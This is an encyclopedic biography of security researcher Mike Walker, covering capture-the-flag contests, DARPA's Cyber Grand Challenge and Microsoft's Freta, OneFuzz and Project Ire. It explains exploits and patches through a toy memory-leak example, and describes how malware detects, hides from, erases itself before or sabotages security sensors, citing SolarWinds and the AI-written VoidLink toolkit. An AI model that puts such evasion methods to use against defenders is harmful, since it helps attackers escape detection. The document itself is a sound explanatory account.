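# Mike Walker: from hacking contests to DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and Microsoft

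## Red teams and hacking contests: Walker's career before DARPA

Mike Walker is an American computer security researcher best known for the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which machines attacked and repaired software without human help. He ran it for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense. DARPA (2016) called the final "the world's first all-machine cyber hacking tournament". The players in earlier tournaments were people, and Walker had been one of them. In a Federal News Radio interview, Serbu (2014) introduced him as "a former hacker".

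Walker worked in the security industry before joining DARPA as a programme manager in January 2013. Later that year, DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge, with a first prize of $2 million. The qualifying round was held in June 2015 and the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, when Walker's term at the agency was coming to an end. He moved to Microsoft, where he became a senior director at Microsoft Research and led projects on malware detection and automated testing.

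He is not the Mike Walker who is an economist at the UK Competition and Markets Authority, or Steven H. Walker, the engineer who headed DARPA from 2017 and is the "Walker" in many stories about the agency from then on.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

All software contains flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw or blocks its use.

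Parrot, an invented program, repeats whatever a visitor sends. The visitor sends a word and its length, and Parrot replies with that many characters from memory, starting where it stored the word. If the visitor sends "cat" and 3, the reply is "cat". If the visitor sends "cat" and 300, the reply is "cat" followed by the next 297 characters in memory, which might include somebody's password. The vulnerability is that Parrot doesn't check the stated length against the real one. The exploit is the message "cat, 300", and the patch is one extra line that compares the lengths and refuses a mismatch.

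One way to find such a flaw is to read the program and notice the missing line. Another is fuzzing, which means running the program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer that tries random lengths will sooner or later send Parrot a request for four billion characters, and the program will run past the end of the memory it may read and crash. The crash shows that something is wrong, but a person still has to work out why, whether an attacker could use it, and how to repair it. Fuzzing began as a tool for hackers and security auditors and only later became part of ordinary software development, as Walker noted years afterward in *Introducing Microsoft's New Open Source Fuzzing Platform*, a talk for programmers.

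A red team is a group hired to attack an organisation's systems to find their weaknesses. The US standards institute's definition, which DARPA has adopted for its own work, stresses that the group has authorisation and imitates a likely adversary. Without that authorisation, the attacks would be a crime. *Keep telling yourself*, a Sandia National Laboratories press release about its own red team, describes two years of attacks at customers' invitation, under a headline that says the team "hacks all computer defenses". The headline is a boast, but it fits the usual experience of the trade, because defenders have to close every way in and attackers need only one.

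### One round of capture the flag

Hackers practise these skills against each other in contests called capture the flag, or CTF. The longest-running one takes place at DEF CON, a large yearly hacker conference. Fuzyll, who spent six years collecting the files of past games, traces it to 1996 in *The DEFCON CTF VM* (2016). The attack-and-defence format dates from 2002. In 2005, new organisers shifted the focus to exploiting and patching compiled programs, which players receive as machine code without the readable source code.

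Eight to twenty teams compete in a final. Each gets a computer running the same set of programs, which the organisers have written for the contest with deliberate flaws. Each program has access to a flag, a short string of random characters that stands for secret data. Teams steal flags from each other's machines and patch the flaws in their own. They also have to keep their programs working for automated users, called pollers, that connect at random times. The score is generally uptime (the share of time a team's programs were available) multiplied by the value of the flags it has stolen.

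Suppose two teams, Ash and Birch, each look after a copy of Parrot for an hour. Every five minutes the organisers write a new flag into each copy's memory, a hundred characters past the stored word. A team scores one point for each flag it steals.

Nobody scores for the first twenty minutes because both teams are still studying the program. Then Ash spots the missing check, sends "cat, 300" to Birch's machine and finds the flag in the reply. It does the same after every refresh. At minute 40, Birch checks its network traffic log and notices a three-letter word with a stated length of 300. It patches its copy properly, without losing any uptime, and sends the same message to Ash. By then Ash has four flags.

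The result depends on what Ash did with its own copy of Parrot at minute 20. If Ash did nothing, Birch has time to take four flags too. If Ash switched it off, Birch gets nothing, but the pollers find Ash's service down for forty minutes out of sixty. Ash might instead have written a hasty patch that refuses any word longer than ten letters. This stops Birch from taking the flag, but if half the pollers send longer words, half their visits fail from then on.

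| Ash's choice at minute 20 | Ash's uptime | Ash's score | Birch's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Parrot alone | 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Switch Parrot off | 33% | 1.3 | 0 |
| Refuse words over ten letters | 67% | 2.7 | 0 |
| Compare the two lengths | 100% | 4.0 | 0 |

Because the score is a product, a team that only defends ends up with zero, as does a team that steals flags while its own programs are down for the whole game. A patch denies points to other teams but adds none to the score of the team that writes it, and a clumsy patch reduces uptime. Attacking is also risky, since the victim may learn an exploit each time it is used.

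A real final is much harder than this. Teams handle several programs at once and usually patch them by editing the bytes of the machine code directly. According to Fuzyll, flags in some years were worth more if they came from programs that few teams had managed to exploit, which rewarded work on difficult flaws. The format has lasted. Carnegie Mellon University described the 2025 DEF CON final as an attack-and-defence game too.

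Most other contests, including the DEF CON qualifying round, use the "Jeopardy" style, in which teams solve set problems for points without attacking each other's machines. This style is far easier to stage. U+237B NOT CHECKMARK's *Ghost in the Shellcode* (2022), a memoir by a member of the team that won the 2009 DEF CON final, describes how the winners decided to run their own contest. They wanted an attack-and-defence format but had about eight weeks to prepare, so they settled for Jeopardy.

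### Jobs before 2013

Nearly everything on record about Walker's early career comes from biographies published by his employers and by conferences. These repeat each other, often word for word, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The public record does not include his education, the names of his contest teams, or the dates of his jobs before 2013.

The fullest biography of Walker accompanied *Machine vs. Machine*, his August 2015 talk at a USENIX computing conference. It lists his industry roles as security software developer, red team analyst, enterprise security architect (someone who plans a whole organisation's defences) and research lab leader.

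Walker worked at Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), an information technology company, on a red team named "Strikeforce". He carried out red team engagements and helped develop the team's vulnerability scanner, HEAT. CSC sold security assessments under the Strikeforce name. These included a search for weaknesses in the customer's systems and ended with a list of gaps and a plan for closing them (CSC, 2010).

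A vulnerability scanner automates the early part of such a job by probing the machines on a network and reporting the weaknesses it recognises. HEAT was in use by November 2001, when Johnny (2001) praised its "blinding speed" in *Re: Vulnerability Scanner*, a post to a mailing list for penetration testers, and mentioned having used it on hundreds of assessments. He had also worked on HEAT as a developer, and called the passage a shameless plug. He was evidently Johnny Long, whom Greenberg (2007) profiled in Forbes as a researcher at CSC. The post does not show when Walker worked on HEAT.

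Scanners of this kind mostly look for flaws already described. HEAT could have reported Parrot's missing check only if a developer had first added a test for it. Finding unknown flaws still took an expert, and Walker seems to have turned to that problem before he joined the government. According to his Microsoft staff biography, *Mike Walker*, he was a "principal vulnerability researcher" before DARPA and worked on tools that would bring supercomputer-scale automation to software safety. Microsoft published the biography after the Cyber Grand Challenge had made him known for such work, so the description may reflect some hindsight. But the note to a talk he gave in January 2014, a year into the DARPA job, already lists "machine reasoning about software" among his research interests.

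Walker was also a principal at the Intrepidus Group, a security firm, where he worked on red teams that tested American financial and energy infrastructure. The biographies name no clients and describe no findings, which is unsurprising because a red team's findings show how to break into the client's systems.

His first documented work for DARPA was as an attacker. The agency's Safer Warfighter Communications (SAFER) programme aimed to develop technology for using the internet safely while a third party tries to block the connection or discover users' identities and locations. DARPA wanted it to support e-mail, instant messaging, streaming video and internet telephony. This is difficult because hiding a user's traffic usually means sending it by an indirect route, which adds delay, and voice calls tolerate little delay.

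Walker served on the red team that attacked the prototypes, and he found flaws in them. The 2015 biography calls the prototypes "communications technologies" and Microsoft's calls them "anonymity technologies"; both descriptions fit the programme. Neither biography explains what the flaws were. In a system of this kind, a flaw that reveals who is talking to whom can be serious even if it gives the attacker no control over any computer. Walker's red team work must have come after DARPA's call for proposals, which Military & Aerospace Electronics (2010) reported in May 2010, because there were no SAFER prototypes to attack before then. The biographies place the work before January 2013.

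### Player, author and coach

Alongside these jobs, Walker played in the DEF CON finals, wrote challenges for the DEF CON game, and coached teams. According to his USENIX biography, he "helped lead" teams at the highest international level. A nearly identical biography, printed with Walker and Wiens's *Machine vs. Machine* (2015), a DEF CON talk from the same month, has "led" instead, but the more modest wording is safer.

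Contest archives do not fill in the details. CTFtime (2012), which records results, lists teams rather than people. Teams that published their line-ups tended to use nicknames. The Underminers' *DefCon CTF 2007 Qualifications* (2007), for example, credits players such as "plato", "fury" and "shiruken". Walker may well appear under such a nickname, but unless it is known, no team, year or placing can be attached to him.

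According to the archives, 303 teams entered the DEF CON qualifying round in 2012, and the top ten went through to the final. A place in the final was therefore a distinction, though few people outside the hobby would have recognised it. According to U+237B NOT CHECKMARK, there were only four other contests when Ghost in the Shellcode began in 2010, two of them academic, and older hackers dismissed all of them as toys. Most of those critics have since changed their minds. Jordan Wiens, who gave the 2015 DEF CON talk with Walker, was one of the organisers of Ghost in the Shellcode.

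Walker also mentored the Computer Security Competition Club at Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, in Virginia. A student who helped to found a computer security club there wrote in HuffPost that members were afraid to practise attacks, which might look immoral or be illegal, but could not see how to learn defence without understanding attack. Capture-the-flag contests gave them targets they had permission to break into. Students at the school now run an international contest, TJCTF.

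Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by "Mudge", was by Walker's account the first person from the hacking community to become a DARPA programme manager. He ran Cyber Fast Track, a programme DARPA started in 2010 that let hackers do security research for the government without going through ordinary contracting. Walker went to many of Zatko's talks about the programme. In remarks published in *DARPA*, a Department of Defense news story from the week of the 2016 final, Walker said he was inspired by the common ground Zatko had found between the agency and the hackers, and proud to follow in the same tradition.

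Walker drew on the contest in his work at DARPA. On 18 January 2014, a year after joining the agency, he summed up his programme in one question at ShmooCon, a hacker conference in Washington: "Could a purpose-built supercomputer play DEFCON capture the flag?" (Walker, 2014, *Introducing DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*).

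## Full autonomy: the Cyber Grand Challenge, 2013 to 2016

When Walker asked at ShmooCon whether a supercomputer could play capture the flag, DARPA had already been offering $2 million for the best attempt for nearly three months. The game represented the slower contest between real intruders and the people who find and patch software flaws. Walker told reporters in July 2016 that intruders can use an unknown flaw for an average of 312 days before anyone discovers it, and that the software's maker then takes a median of 24 days to issue a patch. People did all of this work, which took almost a year, and Walker wanted machines that could do it in minutes or seconds.

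DARPA's rules called such a machine a cyber reasoning system. It takes an unfamiliar program, finds a flaw, proves the flaw is real and writes a patch, without human help. A scanner like HEAT finds only known flaws, and a fuzzer finds flaws but leaves the rest of the work to an analyst. Given only the machine code of Parrot, the invented program with the unchecked length, a cyber reasoning system would have to produce both the message "cat, 300" and the patch.

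### The rules and the reasons for them

Walker wanted to give the first machines "a league of their own", as he put it in his USENIX abstract, because he didn't expect them to be able to compete with human experts. He later compared the contest to a 1970 chess tournament between computer programs, whose successors eventually beat the best human players.

Teams could enter on a funded track or an open track. DARPA paid seven teams on the funded track to develop their proposals. The open track admitted anyone who could cover their own costs, which brought in contest hackers and small groups as well as established laboratories. Four of the seven finalists came from the open track, including a two-person team of a professor and a postdoctoral researcher from the University of Idaho.

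All the programs ran on DECREE, a platform that DARPA built on top of Linux and released on 3 June 2014. Programs use system calls to request services from their operating system. DECREE has only seven, compared with hundreds in Linux. They let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, claim memory, give memory back and get random numbers, but not save a file. An analysis tool has to model every call that a program might make, so the short list saved the teams a lot of tedious work and let them compete on analysis. It also made the contest safer, because DECREE programs run nowhere else and an attack on one can't be used against real computers. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that many members of the team, which came third, thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

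DARPA had every program newly written, so no machine could look up its flaws. The programmers planted the flaws and supplied an attack for each one, which gave the referees an answer key. They also supplied thousands of automatic tests to check that a patched program still worked.

Human players steal a flag to show that their exploit works. DARPA wanted something a referee could check automatically, so it asked for a proof of vulnerability, which could take two forms in the final. A machine could crash a rival's program with agreed values in two of the processor's registers, one of which holds the address of the next instruction. An attacker with that much control can often run their own code. Alternatively, the machine could use a flaw like Parrot's to make the program leak four consecutive bytes from a page of secret data.

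In the final, teams could also download each other's patched programs. Without this rule, a team could break an existing exploit by shifting a program's data a few bytes, without fixing the flaw. The rule also encouraged several teams to hide back doors in their patches in case a rival copied them. One team added a decoy flaw that looked easy to exploit in analysis tools but was unreachable on the contest's hardware, and several opponents wasted attacks on it. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an account by the people who designed the scoring, found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by accident. Shellphish's members thought rival patches too dangerous to analyse closely, because they might contain code that crashed or clogged the tools.

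Finally, nobody could intervene during play. The competing systems ran on supercomputers that DARPA supplied. These had no wired or wireless link to the outside, and a robot arm carried data out on Blu-ray discs. If an expert could step in, the score would partly reflect that person's skill. The ban also forced teams to turn every technique they knew into an algorithm.

### Guessing and solving

Suppose Parrot now ignores all visitors until they send a number *x* for which 3*x* + 7 = 12,352. A fuzzer has to guess *x* from about four billion possible numbers, so it may never get far enough to test the lengths.

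Symbolic execution solves the equation instead. The tool runs the program with an unknown, *x*, in place of a real input and records what the program does to it. At the fork where Parrot either accepts the visitor or hangs up, the tool records the condition for each branch. A constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy such conditions, returns 4,115. But every fork can double the number of routes through a program, so thirty forks in a row can give more than a billion routes, too many to follow one by one.

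Shellphish's tool, Driller, combined the two methods. The fuzzer ran first and kept any input that reached new code. The symbolic executor retraced only those inputs, looked for branches that the fuzzer had never taken, and solved for an input that would take them. The fuzzer then continued from that input. With Parrot, the solver would supply 4,115 and the fuzzer would try lengths until the program crashed.

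Mayhem, the entry from a Pittsburgh company called ForAllSecure, used a similar mixture. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018), Brumley, who headed the company, attributed 67% of the bugs Mayhem found to fuzzing and 33% to symbolic execution. These figures understate the contribution of symbolic execution, because it often reached a promising piece of code and the fuzzer then completed the last step.

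To turn a crash into a proof, Shellphish's machine, Mechanical Phish, changed the crashing input one byte at a time to find which bytes ended up in which registers, then filled in the values the referee required. In harder cases, it used symbolic execution to solve for the input bytes that would produce those values.

### The qualifier of June 2015

Of the 104 teams that registered, 28 got through two practice runs and reached the qualifier on 3 June 2015, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event*. The machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs, while human contests typically set about ten programs over 48 hours. To score on a program, a machine had to submit a patch that stopped at least one of the program author's attacks. Proving a flaw doubled the score, and at this stage any crash from an illegal memory access or instruction counted as proof.

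The organisers knew of 590 flaws in the programs. Together the machines fixed all of them, counting the best patch for each flaw from any team, but Walker said that no single team came close to that total.

Sources differ on how many of the 131 programs the machines proved to be flawed. Walker gave 73%, which is 95 or 96 programs. LegitBS, the group that ran the DEF CON contest in those years, wrote that the teams found flaws in "more than 99", or about 76%. Walker counted only flaws that a machine had both found and proved, so LegitBS may have used a looser test, but neither explained how they counted. By either figure, no machine succeeded on about a quarter of the programs.

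The machines were able to fix flaws they couldn't find because some of their patches were generic, adding safety checks throughout a program. Such checks usually make the program slower. Walker was more impressed by the point patches, which repair one particular flaw, and he said the qualifier had produced some very effective ones.

Each of the seven finalists received $750,000 to prepare for the final. Shellphish had built its qualifying entry in two and a half weeks.

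### The price of a patch

The final consisted of rounds of at least five minutes. In every round, a machine earned points for each challenge in play, a challenge being one program or a few that worked together:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked and how much time and memory it used. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the machine's copy in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals whose copies the machine exploited. Price and colleagues give the formula without the factor of 100, but Lunge Technology's archive of round scores lists a maximum of 400 points per challenge, which matches the formula with that factor included.

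A patch put the program out of action for one round while rivals examined it. Here is how one round might go for a machine's copy of Parrot:

| What happens in the round | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine does nothing and nobody attacks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| The machine does nothing and a rival exploits its copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| The machine exploits three rivals and stays safe | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 300 |
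| The copy is down for a patch | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A team loses 200 points for a patch if nobody is attacking. It regains 100 in each later round in which a rival would otherwise have broken in, so even a perfect patch has to stop attacks in three rounds to produce a net gain. Most patches had no chance of doing so, because the machines proved flaws in only 20 of the final's 82 challenges.

Shellphish wrongly expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the challenges, so its system, Mechanical Phish, patched almost everything and lost around 17,000 points to downtime. The team later calculated that it would have come second if it had never patched, and first if it had patched each program only after using its own exploit against the other teams.

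Mayhem patched only ten programs. It also sent rivals inputs that crashed their programs without proving a vulnerability, to try to make them waste a round on a patch.

Another weakness in the scoring let teams avoid the penalty for extra memory and processing time, which was meant partly to discourage generic patches. The programs were so small that a single extra page of memory could ruin a score, so the organisers had padded them with a useless PDF file and a calculation on its contents. Teams noticed, removed the padding and used the freed memory and processing time for generic defences.

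### The final and Mayhem's stall

The final began at nine in the morning on 4 August 2016 and ran for 96 rounds. It lasted nine hours and twelve minutes, according to the DARPA archive.

| Machine | Team | Points | Challenges exploited | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 11 | $2 million |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 4 | $1 million |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 15 | $750,000 |
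| Rubeus | DeepRed | 251,759 | 6 | none |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 9 | none |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 2 | none |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 | 6 | none |

DARPA had spent $55 million on the programme by July 2016, while Walker's Microsoft biography describes it as a $58 million contest. The $3.75 million in prizes would account for the gap, but no published breakdown confirms this.

Mayhem won the contest although it was inactive for much of the day. Around the middle of the game, its builders noticed that it had stopped sending attacks. Its power use showed that it was still computing, and they asked to reboot it. The rules allowed a recovery only if there was a fault in the hardware or in the contest's own systems, so the organisers paused the game to look for one. They found none. Vamosi's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* replays a recording in which Walker explains that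 Mayhem had to remain an autonomous system, and "sometimes that means autonomous systems fail".

His refusal was harsh on the team, but it was right. A restart would have been a human repair, and a fully autonomous system has to decide for itself when it needs one. ForAllSecure never established why Mayhem got stuck. Officials told the team that Mayhem was trying to submit work for rounds that had already ended, which suggests a growing backlog. Mayhem had never played a game that long, and DARPA's practice sessions generally lasted about five rounds.

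Mayhem's team assumed it had lost and gave away its T-shirts. But an idle machine still collected 100 or 200 points per challenge, and it never lost a round to a patch. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) extracted the round-by-round scores from DARPA's data. They show that Mayhem led Xandra by 9,544 points after the first 50 rounds. In the remaining 46, Mayhem scored 125,028 points to Xandra's 126,566, and the other five machines all scored less than the stalled Mayhem. Mayhem won because its early attacks gave it a lead and it lost very little by stopping.

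A machine that did nothing all day would have come third, with 258,500 points by fuzyll's count or 255,678 by Team Shellphish's. The counts differ because Shellphish assumed that once anybody had exploited a challenge, the idle machine would stay exposed to that attack for as long as the challenge was in play. Both counts could be too high, since some attacks that failed against patched rivals might have worked on an unpatched machine.

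### Mayhem against people

The DEF CON organisers invited Mayhem to play in their own contest, which began the next day. According to DARPA, Walker said that any finish but last would be "shocking". LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) lists Mayhem last of fifteen teams with 72,047 points, 1,321 behind the next team. Carnegie Mellon's PPP, some of whose players had helped to build Mayhem, won with 113,555 points.

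This was an imperfect test of a machine against people. The organisers moved the whole contest to DECREE so that Mayhem could take part, and they let its builders help it. However, the traffic records listed senders and receivers the wrong way round. Human players noticed and corrected the mistake, but Mayhem could not use the records until its team captain spent a night writing a fix, as he recalled to Vamosi in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*. The programs were also fewer and much harder than in the machines' own final.

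Still, Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days, according to Brumley. It also exploited a bug that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place, which PPP had found but considered too awkward to use. PPP copied some of Mayhem's patches because its players knew they wouldn't contain a hidden back door, as a human team's patches might.

### From DECREE to ordinary software

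The final achieved Walker's main aim by showing that machines could find, prove and patch flaws in unfamiliar programs within hours, without human help. One machine proved a version of "crackaddr", a flaw in the Sendmail mail program that researchers had written papers about because automated tools kept missing it. Walker told Communications of the ACM that this was "a huge thing".

The final is weaker evidence about defence. Every challenge contained a flaw, but the machines proved only about a quarter of the challenges vulnerable, so most patches never faced an attack. In fuzyll's view, the idle machine's score reflects the difficulty of the problem, not a badly designed game. That is fair for the attacks, but the organisers had working attacks for all the planted flaws and didn't use them in the final. Price and colleagues concede that using them might have demonstrated the patching better.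 The qualifier is the better guide to what the patches could do because it did use the organisers' attacks.

DECREE also limits how far the result applies to ordinary software. According to the Department of Defense, Walker said the machines used enormous computing power on small example programs and found bugs less complex than real-world ones. Ordinary software reads files, depends on other programs and makes system calls that DECREE doesn't have. Mechanical Phish could handle Linux programs only if they used no system calls outside a very short list.

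The underlying methods also worked on ordinary software outside DECREE, at least on easy targets. In a separate study, Brumley's group ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, for about five minutes each. It found 13,875 new bugs and turned 250 of them, fewer than one in fifty, into exploits that let an attacker run commands on the computer, at a cost of $21 per exploit.

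## Trusted sensing and automated testing: Walker's work at Microsoft

Walker moved from DARPA to Microsoft after the August 2016 final. His biographies give no date, but he was probably there by July 2018, when work began on Project Freta, his first documented project at the company. Brian Caswell, Freta's architect, joined Microsoft Research that month. According to his Microsoft Research staff profile, *Brian Caswell*, he had worked on SAFER, whose prototypes Walker attacked, and on the Cyber Grand Challenge.

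In 2020, Walker was a senior director in Microsoft Research's special projects group. In September 2026, the text of his Microsoft profile still listed him as a senior director, but the heading was "Research Manager." Freta came from New Security Ventures, a Microsoft team that turns research ideas into prototypes, open-source projects and working products, according to Microsoft's *New Security Ventures*.

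### The value of staying hidden

Walker began his case for Freta with the economics of malware in *Toward trusted sensing for the cloud*, a Microsoft Research blog post of 6 July 2020. Attackers can reuse malware as long as nobody detects it. If a piece of malware costs $1 million to develop and is used on a hundred victims, it costs the attacker $10,000 per victim. But if the first victim finds it and warns the others, the attacker has to spend another $1 million to attack the next one. Walker wanted to make attackers pay the full development cost for every victim, so that stealthy malware would no longer be worth building.

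During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald studied reports of bullet holes in aeroplanes that had returned from combat. He recommended armour where the returning planes had no holes, because planes hit in those places had not come back. Walker argued that reports of cyberattacks have the same survivor bias, because malware that evades or disables a sensor goes unreported. Defenders receive billions of reports a year, but altering existing malware takes almost no effort, so the least skilled attackers account for most of them.

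The analogy is limited because an air force knows how many of its planes are missing, but nobody knows how many intrusions go undetected. When a sensor detects nothing, there may be a skilled intruder or no intruder. Survivor bias is a good reason to build a better sensor, but it is no basis for estimating how much that sensor will find.

Shops put their security cameras out of reach, but most security software runs on the machine it watches, where an intruder may be able to tamper with it. Walker blamed this on backwards compatibility. He said early networked computers had no room on their chips for a separate sensor, and later designs had to keep working with older software.

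Cloud computing offers a better place for a sensor. Cloud providers rent out virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, and run many of them on each physical machine. A program called a hypervisor keeps the virtual machines separate, and a sensor there can observe one from outside. But Tuzel, Bridgman and Zepf (2018) found that a program inside a virtual machine can reliably tell when the hypervisor is behaving unusually. One of their methods uses the processor's cache, which holds recently used data so that it can be read faster. The program clears a piece of memory from the cache, waits, and times how long it takes to read it again. A quick read means that something else has read that memory in the meantime. Malware could then delete itself before the sensor caught it.

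### Four ways to beat a sensor

Walker listed four things that no program should be able to do to a trusted sensor:

- **Detect:** find out that the sensor is there before installing itself.
- **Hide:** stay somewhere the sensor can't see.
- **Burn:** notice the sensor at work and erase or change itself before the sensor captures it.
- **Sabotage:** alter the sensor so that it fails to capture the program.

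Ordinary sensors are vulnerable to all four. The intruders behind the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, put a backdoor into an update of a widely used network administration program. Before contacting its operators, the backdoor looked for certain security programs and drivers and shut down if it found any, according to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack*. The backdoor was already on the machine, so this doesn't quite fit Walker's definition, but the sensor still had no attack to report.

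The same backdoor also attempted sabotage by disabling some security services through the Windows settings database. *SolarWinds Attacks* points out that if the attackers restored the services quickly, an administrator might have no record that the protection had lapsed. This is an example of the survivor bias Walker described. Such sabotage has since become routine. According to Help Net Security's *EDR killers are now standard equipment in ransomware attacks*, the security company ESET tracked nearly 90 tools in active use for disabling security software.

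*Unveiling VoidLink* (Check Point Research, 2026) describes a malware toolkit for Linux machines in the cloud that can hide and delete itself. Its rootkits are programs that change what the operating system reports, so a sensor that requests a list of running programs gets one without VoidLink. If VoidLink detects tampering, it deletes itself, and it can overwrite the files it dropped with random data to prevent recovery. Check Point had seen no real infections, so the report shows what the toolkit was built to do, not how well it works against any particular sensor.

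VoidLink also raises a problem for Walker's economic argument. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concludes that AI wrote almost all of it, probably under one person's direction. If AI makes new malware cheap to develop, forcing attackers to start again will hurt them less than Walker expected in 2020.

### Reading memory from outside

Freta's solution was to separate collecting data from analysing it. A sensor outside the virtual machine copies all of the machine's working memory, and a different computer later examines the copy, called a memory snapshot.

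| What malware tries | How the full Freta design responds |
|---|---|
| Detect | The watched machine contains no sensor to find |
| Hide | The snapshot includes memory that a rootkit conceals from the operating system's own lists |
| Burn | Copying runs no instructions inside the watched machine, so malware should get no warning |
| Sabotage | The analysis runs on another computer, using software designed to withstand malicious data |

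A rootkit can remove a program from a list of running programs, but the program has to be in memory to run. Freta made its own lists of programs, open files, network connections and parts of the kernel (the core of the operating system) from the raw memory. It also reported some of the places where a rootkit had redirected system calls.

Interpreting raw memory was the difficult part. Different versions of the Linux kernel arrange their records differently, and the system places its contents at random addresses to defend against exploits. Many existing tools recovered the layout by running a few instructions on the watched machine, which malware could detect. They also required the operating system to be identified in advance. Freta had to determine both the layout and the operating system from the snapshot alone.

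The team started with Linux because its many public kernels made it the harder target. Microsoft's private information about Windows would have made Windows easier, and Walker thought success with Linux would give people more faith in the approach. At launch, Freta automatically supported more than 4,000 Linux kernels, and Windows support was planned.

An attacker could fill a virtual machine's memory with data designed to exploit the software analyzing it. The team therefore wrote Freta from scratch in Rust, a programming language with built-in protection against memory errors. If Parrot were written in ordinary Rust, it would respond to a visitor's "cat, 300" by stopping with an error rather than reading on into somebody's password. Rust doesn't prevent every mistake, though, and misleading data could still produce a misleading report.

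A snapshot also captures only what is in memory at one moment, so it misses malware that is on disk but not yet running.

### What the public could use

Microsoft let anyone with a Microsoft account upload a snapshot of a Linux machine to the analysis portal and get a report for free. But only Microsoft's researchers could use the sensor, which the team had finished in the winter of 2019 for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The sensor could copy a running virtual machine's memory without interrupting the machine.

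Everyone else had to make their own snapshots. Microsoft's *How To Capture an Image* gives four methods. Two use the hypervisor, through a checkpoint in Hyper-V or a snapshot in VMware. The other two use AVML or LiME, tools that run inside the watched machine. With either tool, the public version failed on burn, because malware already on the machine could detect the tool starting and delete itself, and on sabotage, because a rootkit that controlled the kernel could interfere with the copying.

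Hyper-V was better, but Walker called its checkpoints only "a reasonable approximation" of the surprise that trusted sensing needs, and he made no such claim for VMware. People who rent a virtual machine usually don't control the hypervisor, so many of the cloud customers Freta was meant for would have been left with its weakest form, which relied on AVML or LiME.

Walker's post reports no trial in which attackers tried to evade even the complete system. This is surprising because he had pitted each machine's software against six rivals at DARPA. The four properties remained design goals without a comparable public test.

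### Fuzzing moves to the developers

Project OneFuzz applied automation at an earlier stage, while programmers were still writing the software. Microsoft Research had offered customers a fuzzing service, but closed it on 25 June 2020. Microsoft Research's *Microsoft Security Risk Detection* explains that the industry was moving from audits by professional testers to automatic tests run by developers.

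Fuzzing had been effective but awkward because specialists had to attach separate tools to a program to feed it inputs, track which code each input reached, and catch errors. By 2020, developers could build all three functions into a test version of the program using free tools, many of them pioneered by Google.

For example, an ordinary fuzzer that sends "cat, 300" to Parrot may miss the bug, because Parrot answers without crashing. If the developer builds Parrot with AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds memory checks, the same message stops the program as soon as it reads past the end of the word. The fuzzer no longer needs to find a request large enough to cause a crash.

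Developers still needed a way to run these tests on many machines and sort the results. OneFuzz did both. Microsoft's *Project OneFuzz* dates the tool to 15 September 2020. Walker presented it at CppCon, a conference for C++ programmers, with Justin Campbell, whose group at Microsoft worked on Windows security. A developer added one command to the build system, the software that assembles a program from its source code. OneFuzz then ran the tests on anything from a few virtual machines to thousands of processor cores, and let different fuzzers exchange useful inputs. It removed duplicate crashes, kept the ones it could reproduce, and notified the developers, who could open a live debugging session to see what had gone wrong.

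Microsoft had used OneFuzz internally for about a year before releasing it, Kovacs reported in *Microsoft Releases Open Source Fuzzing Framework for Azure*. Windows teams ran it continuously in Azure, and Microsoft credited it with helping them strengthen Windows before new versions shipped. Microsoft didn't say in the announcement how many flaws they found, so it is hard to judge how much difference the tool made.

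OneFuzz was much less autonomous than the machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge. It found flaws and produced inputs that reproduced them, but it didn't prove that an attacker could take control, and it didn't write patches. The contest's machines had to work without human help, but Microsoft could sensibly leave the remaining work to its developers, who have the source code and know what their program is supposed to do. A repair made before release also causes customers no downtime.

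### Both projects go back inside Microsoft

When Microsoft released OneFuzz, it promised to keep maintaining and expanding the public version, and it did so for about three years. In a notice of 31 August 2023, preserved in a copy of Microsoft's *OneFuzz* (2023), the team said it was too small to serve both the public and the company and would archive the project. GitHub data collected by Ecosyste.ms show that the project is archived, which makes it read-only, and that it was last changed on 1 November 2023.

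OneFuzz had by then moved out of the research group. Caswell's profile says it "graduated" to a fully funded effort in the Windows organisation, and Microsoft's guide to Windows security still listed it as a service in May 2026. That month, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduced a separate bug-finding system based on language models. Outsiders can still copy and modify the old OneFuzz code, but they no longer get Microsoft's improvements.

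Freta's status is less clear. On 14 February 2024, Microsoft added a note to Walker's post saying that the portal was no longer open to the public, without giving a reason or a closing date. The New Security Ventures page still listed Freta among its current projects in September 2026, but as a "prototype exploration".

### Project Ire

Project Ire, the latest work Walker is known to have taken part in, uses some of Freta's technology. He and nine co-authors described it in *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, a Microsoft Research post of 5 August 2025. Freta listed what was in a machine's memory and left the interpretation to an analyst. Ire examines a software file instead of a snapshot of a whole machine, and decides for itself whether the file is malware.

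A language model directs the work. It uses tools that reconstruct the program's logic from its machine code, and test environments based on Freta that analyse memory. It records its evidence as it goes, checks its claims against statements from human experts, then classifies the file as malicious or harmless.

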